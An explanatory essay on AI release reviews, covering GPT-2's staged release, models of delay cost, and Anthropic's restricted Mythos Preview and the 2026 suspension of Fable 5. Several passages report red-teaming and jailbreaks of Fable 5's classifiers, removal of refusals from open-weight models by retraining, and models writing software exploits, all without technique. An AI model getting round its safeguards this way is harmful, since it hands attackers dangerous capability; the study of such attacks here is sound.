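# Security Review and the Speed of Release for High-Risk AI Models

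## What a release review does and what it can get wrong

A release review is any procedure that decides whether a developer makes an AI model available, when, to whom and with what limits. The reviewer may be a company's own safety committee or a government office with the power to block a release. Such reviews mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because nobody has yet seen what those models do in the world. A model that helps an engineer find faults in software can help an intruder find the same faults. Reviewers can therefore err by approving a dangerous model, which gets people hurt, or by holding back a useful one, which deprives people of its benefits. The news rarely covers the second kind of loss.

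### From a trained model to public access

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, but gives the developer only a rough idea of what the model can do. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn of a system's capabilities only after training or even after deployment. So the review starts with capability tests, in which testers give the model tasks from dangerous fields, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets.

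The developer then adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, or use a classifier (a second, smaller model) to block them before they reach the model. Testers then look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Sometimes the developer presents the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Builders and operators of nuclear power plants have to produce the same kind of document.

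The decision that follows need not be a plain yes or no. In Belfield's sketch, a regulator who doubts the evidence can order more tests, more safeguards or further training on different data. If release is approved, the developer may still choose a staged release, opening the model to successively larger groups with checks between stages. It may also limit some capabilities to vetted users, which is known as trusted access. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model, because they find things that testers missed.

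The decision to release a model can rest with the developer, a government or an outside auditor. The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, but it bears all of the lost revenue from a delay and only part of the harm from a bad release. A government can give full weight to harm to outsiders if it has access to the model and staff who understand the tests. An outside auditor is independent, but it relies on the developer for access and usually advises whoever makes the decision. Belfield expects authority to move over time from companies that share their own test results, to third parties such as government AI safety institutes that run the tests, and finally to a regulator that authorises or refuses release. He would apply this procedure only above a threshold of computing power used in training, so that it does not slow down low-risk training runs.

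How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on the form of the release. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests to it, so the developer can tighten a classifier overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's refusals by training it further. The developer may still learn something from monitoring an open-weight model, but too late to change that release, so safety depends almost entirely on the decision made beforehand.

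Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, suggest a middle course in *Position*. They would require developers to publish a small relative of each frontier model, with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters, one to three months after the large one comes out. Outsiders could then study safety methods on the small model and apply the findings to the large one. The experiments they cite show that some methods carry over. But the small model lacks the large one's full abilities by design, so a reviewer could not learn much from it about whether the large one is dangerous.

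### GPT-2, an early staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a prompt. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, including its weights, on 5 November, the date of the report by Synced (2019). OpenAI alone decided when to release each version, and the full release came almost nine months after the announcement.

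*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), OpenAI's technical report on the episode, argues for staged release mainly on the grounds that the company used the time between stages to collect evidence. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote in August that this result made it more cautious. In the same post it said that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public 6.72, so releasing the full model added little risk. OpenAI reported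 "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released it.

By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's plan, but decided against it after talking with the company and other researchers. CSET also says that many machine-learning researchers saw withholding the model as a bid for publicity, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected to how OpenAI did it, above all to its hints of danger without the evidence to support them.

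Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, revisited the fears five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concludes that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less effect than he had expected. Nobody at OpenAI had listed the most disruptive use, which was publishing masses of low-quality text to earn money online. Clark also thinks the slow release backfired somewhat, because it provoked other groups into building and publishing similarly capable models.

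People still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was a mistake. In 2025 the company called that caution outsized and attributed it to a belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, rejected this account. He said that none of the caution rested on such a belief and that the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who raises a concern.

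The best evidence on averted harm comes from after November 2019, when anybody could download the full GPT-2 model. The feared misuse still did not become widespread until better systems were available, so the nine-month delay is unlikely to have prevented much. People probably lost little by waiting, because GPT-2 was not yet good at most of what people now use language models for. Brundage is right that the steps were a sensible procedure, though the forecast behind them was wrong about the timing, as Clark says.

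### Misses, false alarms and delay cost

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. They can release a model that goes on to do serious harm (a miss), or block or restrict one that would have done more good than harm (a false alarm). Even when they correctly release a model, people lose the benefit they would have had from it during the review. A simple formula combines misses, false alarms and delay.

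Net value of review = p·s·H − B·d − (1 − p)·f·L

Here p is the chance that the model is harmful, s is the share of harmful models that the review catches, and H is the harm a harmful model would do. B is the model's benefit per day, and d is the number of days of delay. The false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless models that the reviewers stop, and L is the loss from each false alarm, on top of the loss from delay.

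The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Let the benefit of one day be B = 1, and suppose a harmful model does damage worth 1,000 days of benefit. The review takes 30 days, the length of the US government's review window under Executive Order 14409, and catches 60% of harmful models. It also wrongly stops 10% of harmless models, and each of these mistakes loses 60 days' worth of benefit.

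| | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted, p·s·H | 30 | 60 |
| Delay cost, B·d | −30 | −30 |
| False alarms, (1 − p)·f·L | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Net value | −5.7 | +24.6 |

The same review does more harm than good for models with a 5% chance of harm (p), but clearly does more good than harm when the chance is 10%. The break-even point is about 5.9%. In practice nobody can estimate p that precisely for a new model, which makes it hard to settle the matter by calculation. If the reviewers did the same work faster, in 10 days, the break-even point would fall to about 2.6%.

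The biggest thing the formula leaves out is that delay itself can reduce harm by giving others time to prepare. Software makers can repair the faults that a new model is able to find, and schools and banks can change their procedures. Suppose that 30 days of preparation would prevent 30% of the harm from dangerous models that the review misses. At p = 5%, this adds 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 6, and the net value rises from −5.7 to +0.3. The delay has this benefit only if people outside the developer know that the model is coming and have the means to act.

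The formula has other omissions. A competitor may release an equivalent model during the wait, in which case the harm prevented and the benefit lost are both smaller than the formula implies. The developer may also test more carefully because it expects a review, and counting the models the review catches would miss this benefit. Finally, because H is a single average, it does not distinguish a thousand small frauds from one irreversible disaster.

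### Waiting in order to learn

Economists have studied the broader question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. There is some probability of a disaster, meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. In a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology is by then.

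As time passes without a disaster, society lowers its belief μ that one will come, according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming. A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain from doing so exceeds μ·λ·η times the loss from being stuck with it, where η is the chance that the switch is irreversible. Sectors with little potential for damage meet this condition first, and the others follow as the belief falls. The best path of adoption is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later.

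Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, a 50% chance that a sector cannot go back to its old technology, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows along with its capability, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with output.

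These figures depend on the inputs, and the two economists ask for caution. At the pace of learning they assume, a decade without a disaster lowers the belief from 20% to about 13%, but thirty days lower it only to 19.93%. If people learned only from the passing of time, a month's delay would be close to worthless. The value of a short review therefore has to come from the tests that reviewers run in that month or the preparation that others do.

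Acemoglu and Lensman also explain why unregulated developers would move too fast. A firm counts the harm to itself but leaves out some of the harm to others, so it adopts the new technology earlier than it should. A uniform tax on the technology slows adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt it, and the sectors most dangerous to society may be those where firms themselves would suffer the least harm. In their model, as long as firms ignore part of the damage, a regulator can always improve on no regulation by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring high-damage sectors from using the technology until a set date. This supports risk tiers, which are classes of models or uses that each receive a set depth of review according to their expected harm. To set them, the regulator must know roughly which uses are dangerous.

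The economist Joshua Gans replied that the case for delay rests on one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that people learn about the danger at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms are discovered only through use. In his own two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology by then.

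If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours speed, sometimes even when the technology's expected immediate harm exceeds its benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the benefit is 1 per period, the damage is 10 if the technology is harmful, and a second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Someone who looks only at the present would adopt if the chance of harm is below 10%. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, so society can decide whether to keep it in the second. With the value of that choice included, Gans's payoff stays positive up to a chance of harm of about 17%. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist should adopt more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, while a moderate pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt at all, may find a limited trial worthwhile.

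Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This seems right for a capability such as breaking into computers, which testers can measure on a closed network. Gans's strongest examples involve human behaviour, such as a new social media algorithm that may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it. The history of GPT-2 supports his view, because OpenAI's staff imagined what a sophisticated adversary would do but did not foresee that people would generate large amounts of cheap text for profit. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, since Acemoglu and Lensman name learning from early use as a reason to experiment in a few sectors, though they leave it to future work.

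Staged release tries to get both kinds of learning. But in Gans's model, a first stage that reaches only 5% of eventual users has only a 5% chance of revealing a harm, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, which may not be the case when a new model differs a lot from the last. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. His objection is strongest for open-weight models, which don't meet Gans's condition that a release be reversible.

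### How easy cases slow the hard ones

So far the delay d has been a fixed number. In a working office most of it may be waiting time, and the waiting time of each case depends on all the others. Imagine an office that can complete 4 reviews a month on average, handles them one at a time and gives every submission the same procedure. Submissions arrive at random, 3.6 a month on average, and some reviews take longer than others. For the simplest queue of this kind, in which review times vary randomly as well, the textbook formula gives an average wait before the review begins of

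λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

where λ now stands for submissions per month and μ for capacity. The result is 3.6 / (4 × 0.4) = 2.25 months, although a review itself takes only about a week.

If 1.6 of the 3.6 monthly submissions carry little risk and the office exempts them, the remaining 2 wait 2 / (4 × 2) = 0.25 months. Reducing the caseload by 44% therefore cuts the wait by 89%. To get the same wait while still reviewing everything, the office would need capacity for 6 reviews a month, 50% more than it has.

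An office working at 90% of capacity has almost no slack, so whenever several submissions arrive together, a backlog forms that takes months to clear. The backlog delays high-risk models as much as the rest, which also hurts the people waiting for them. In the worked example above, the review was worth +24.6 at p = 10%. With a delay of 68 days (2.25 months), its value drops to about −13.

Exempting some models from review is risky because someone has to sort the submissions before anyone has examined them closely, and the review will miss any dangerous model placed in the exempt group. A light check of that group, taking about a day, would catch some of the sorting errors and keep most of the time saved.

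### Why reviews seldom get lighter

Review bodies are often slow to adopt risk tiers and exemptions, despite how much these save. Institutional inertia is the tendency of a review body to keep its procedures after the risk, the evidence or the caseload has changed. It has several causes that would exist even if every reviewer were competent and well-meaning.

Reviewers are blamed more for missing a harmful model than for delaying a useful one. A miss can lead to victims and headlines, and the reviewer's signature is on the approval. The people who would have gained from a model that came three months late usually never find out. The same pattern is familiar from drug regulation, the usual comparison in this debate. In terms of the formula, the reviewer is held responsible for p·s·H and hardly at all for B·d or L. Suppose that another 60 days of testing would raise the share of harmful models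 caught from 60% to 65%. At p = 5%, the extra testing would avert harm worth 2.5 and lose benefits worth 60, but a reviewer blamed only for misses would still order it. Developers have the opposite bias, for the reasons Acemoglu and Lensman give, so moving the decision between reviewers and developers replaces one bias with the other.

Rules also outlast the technology they were written for. GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, by one public estimate. Clark put the cost of repeating the work in 2024 at around $250, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20. A licensing rule for models of GPT-2's level might have looked reasonable in 2019, but within five years it would have applied to hobby projects. Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated, because developers keep using more of it. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Belfield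 accordingly says the current threshold should rise over time. If a legislature writes the number into a statute, it has to amend the statute to change it, and it may be slow to do so.

Staffing can also cause delays. A review office's budget and posts are set for a year or longer, but developers submit models whenever they finish them. When the office is near full capacity, a small increase in submissions can make the wait much longer. If submissions in the queue example rise from 3.6 to 3.8 a month, the average wait rises from 2.25 to 4.75 months. The office then has no one free to redesign the procedure that is causing the backlog.

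Finally, institutions usually make someone responsible for adding a step after something goes wrong, but rarely for removing one. Clark calls policy a ratchet, meaning that a government will never have less power later than people give it today. His cautionary example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he believes has had a chilling effect on reactor construction. When he wrote this, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic, another AI developer, so he had an interest in lighter rules, and one example doesn't show that institutions in general behave this way. The mechanism is still plausible, because whoever removes a safety step becomes personally responsible for the next accident and gets little credit for the time saved.

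One remedy is a review clock, a fixed time limit with a rule for what happens when it runs out. It makes delay visible because an office that overruns has to explain why. But it does not add reviewers, so an understaffed office will produce more misses if the developer may release the model once time is up, and more false alarms if silence counts as refusal.

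## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer limits access to defenders

Seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, Anthropic withheld a model on much stronger evidence of danger. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic made this decision itself, though it had been discussing the model with US officials.

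A delay can reduce harm if people use the time to prepare. Glasswing is an unusually direct test of this, because Anthropic publishes how many flaws it has reported and how many the software's maintainers have fixed.

### Evidence of danger

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Without human guidance, Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. It also wrote many exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

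The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

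Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. The model failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. A newer version had completed both simulations by May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

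In 2019 the EFF objected that OpenAI hinted at danger without showing evidence. Anthropic had more evidence, and a government tester confirmed part of it. Anthropic could still have released the model with classifiers to block harmful requests, but it judged that no developer yet had strong enough safeguards. Such safeguards are hard to build because an engineer and an intruder may send the same request. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first.

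### Who received access

Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, which help volunteers deal with the results. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that they send to the model and $125 per million that it writes.

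On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included operators in power, water and healthcare, and makers of software that many other organisations use. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

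This way of choosing makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible per partner, since one repair in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how it applied the rule.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

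The 22 May update *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Organisations that own their code and employ people to maintain it often fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

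Open-source software has been much slower to fix, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produces candidate flaws, some of them wrong. A candidate goes to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report. The project's maintainers then have to write a patch. By May the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

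A post on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) preserves the first totals for reports and patches at all severity levels. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the later totals and also counts flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
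| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3 flaws a day, and the backlog tripled. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The true shortfall is somewhat smaller. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without a public notice, and the newest reports are only days old. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of them describe no real flaw. But maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports by November, which suggests that writing the patch is the slow part for most reports. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

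Anthropic's May figure sounds better, at an average of two weeks from report to patch for a serious flaw. But it probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out those that were taking longer to fix. Even if all 629 patches in the later totals were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39% of that group after more than five months. The real share is almost certainly lower, because some of the patches must be for flaws reported later.

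The outside firms are a bottleneck too. By November they had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 flaws had reached maintainers through this route. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

Outsiders have questioned the counts. After almost five months, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 202 flaws marked as fixed, while the dashboard gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic has since corrected some totals downwards,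 and it acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data. He called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details, which left little that anyone could verify. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a public description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that people can later check that it has not altered the record. The fingerprint proves what Anthropic knew and when, but not how much the finding matters. The number of patches is the better measure of progress, as Anthropic says.

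### How long the head start can last

The defenders' head start lasts from the day they receive the model until attackers can use a comparable one without effective safeguards. That comparable model will most likely be open-weight, so the usual estimate of the head start is the lag between the best closed and best open-weight models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models' average lag behind the frontier since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, gives a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from February on short exercises and one from November 2025 on the longer network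 attack. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months.

Counting from 7 April gives these dates for when the head start would end:

| Estimate | Lag | End of the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | early August 2026 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | early August to early November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | early October to early November 2026 |

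Anthropic was more optimistic about the time available. On 2 June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The lag estimates may be too short for this model. They describe how open-weight developers have followed past progress, but Mythos Preview was a jump, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), rated GLM-5.2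 below several closed models already on public sale.

However, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview if the target is badly defended.

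Among closed models the lead was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, and AISI counts both it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Anthropic made a newer model, Fable 5, generally available in June. Both companies kept their models on their own servers, so these releases did not end the head start in the same way. How much of it remained depended on how well the companies' safeguards worked.

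A reasonable range for the head start is therefore about four to eight months, perhaps longer. Almost seven months in, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The share of harm prevented may be different, since a fix in a major browser protects far more people than one in an obscure program. Still, most of the known flaws were unpatched when the head start would have ended under the shorter estimates.

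Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, and an attacker can study the patch to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases. It did so after the fixes were public but before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and early access to a model that finds flaws does not shorten that time.

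### The costs of a small group

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 partners were at most 0.1% of these. A small software firm whose product runs in a few hundred clinics would be unlikely to meet a standard based on attacks that affect 100 million people. The firm could use Anthropic's public models, which also find many flaws, but it could not use Mythos Preview, which found the hardest ones.

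Independent researchers had a similar problem. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let security professionals use its public models with fewer restrictions, but Anthropic did not open an expanded version with Mythos-class models until 6 October, six months after the launch. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme.

The restriction also affected people who had no interest in security. Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model so far on several programming tests, but Anthropic withheld all of its uses because one was dangerous. Programmers and scientists outside the group went without the model's help until comparable models came out. Nobody has measured this loss, but it should be counted among the harms of delay, just as the lost security work is.

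The US government then kept the group smaller than Anthropic wanted. In late April Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, relaying an anonymous official's account to Bloomberg, reports that the White House opposed this, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint" and reports that the company was still talking with the government about new participants. According to The Star's *White house against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the two sides had only recently begun to mend relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. Because the White House's reasons came from unnamed officials,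 the public could not tell how much the dispute over military use had influenced the decision.

The refusal lasted about five weeks. The June expansion, which followed talks with the government, was more than twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. In roughly six weeks, the first 50 or so partners had each found around 200 flaws rated as serious by the model, whose ratings were generous. At that rate, the 70 excluded organisations would have found about 10,000 such flaws during the delay. The actual number may be much lower, because Anthropic had probably picked the organisations with the most important code first.

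European organisations were among those that got access only in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden among the new countries, citing TechCrunch's account of a Financial Times report. All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named are American. Britain could at least learn about the model from AISI's tests, but the White House's position mattered as much as Anthropic's for European requests to join Glasswing.

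The White House's security concern had some basis. Each new partner is another place where an intruder might steal access. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has an independent 0.1% chance of such a theft. The chance of at least one theft is then 5% with 50 partners, 11% with 120 and 18% with 200. Anthropic could close a stolen account, but the thief would keep any exploits already written.

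### Insiders and attackers

One objection is that limiting access this way favours insiders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and participants can buy access to the model through the three companies' cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which also had access, compete with security firms that did not. Anthropic chose which possible customers got the model, and those companies could find faults in their own products months before their rivals could. Anthropic partly concedes this by suggesting that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run this work.

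The reply is that wider access would have helped attackers, and the patching figures support this. Thousands of reported flaws were still unpatched, so anyone with the same model could have found many of them again and exploited them. The slow repairs are a disappointing result for Glasswing, but they are also a reason not to have released the model to everyone in April.

People who favour open models answer that defenders benefit from access too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, notes that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack. He argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The open-source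 backlog suggests that he is right about the near term, since defenders took months to fix a small share of the flaws even though they knew exactly where they were.

But the danger from attackers only justifies keeping the model from the general public. It does not justify making a vetted researcher or a small hospital supplier wait six months, or keeping most partners' names secret. The justification also weakens with time. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, attackers will have the capability whatever Anthropic decides, and the restriction will mainly hold back people who ask for permission. A developer that withholds a model for this reason should therefore set a date for reviewing the restriction, based on how long open-weight models are expected to take to catch up, and widen access for vetted users well before then.

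## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a government order shuts down released models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

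The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Ten days before the shutdown order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review before release. But the government and Anthropic had not agreed on how to handle problems found after release.

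### Three days of access, then an order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to its partners in Project Glasswing.

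According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total before launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

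According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Trump personally approved the restriction.

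Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model anywhere. By about 10 p.m. all users had lost access.

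R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners. Cloud services register people by email address and don't ask for their nationality. They can estimate a user's location, but users can easily disguise it with commercial software, and knowing that an engineer is in San Francisco does not reveal their citizenship. An American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner without breaking the terms of the order.

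On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

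Sources give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days because they use different end dates. The order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the public had no access for about 19 days. Rasser (2026) gives 18 in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* because he dates the return of public access to 30 June.

### The dispute about the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, set out the government's case on X. He wrote that a partner both sides trusted had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other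 countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

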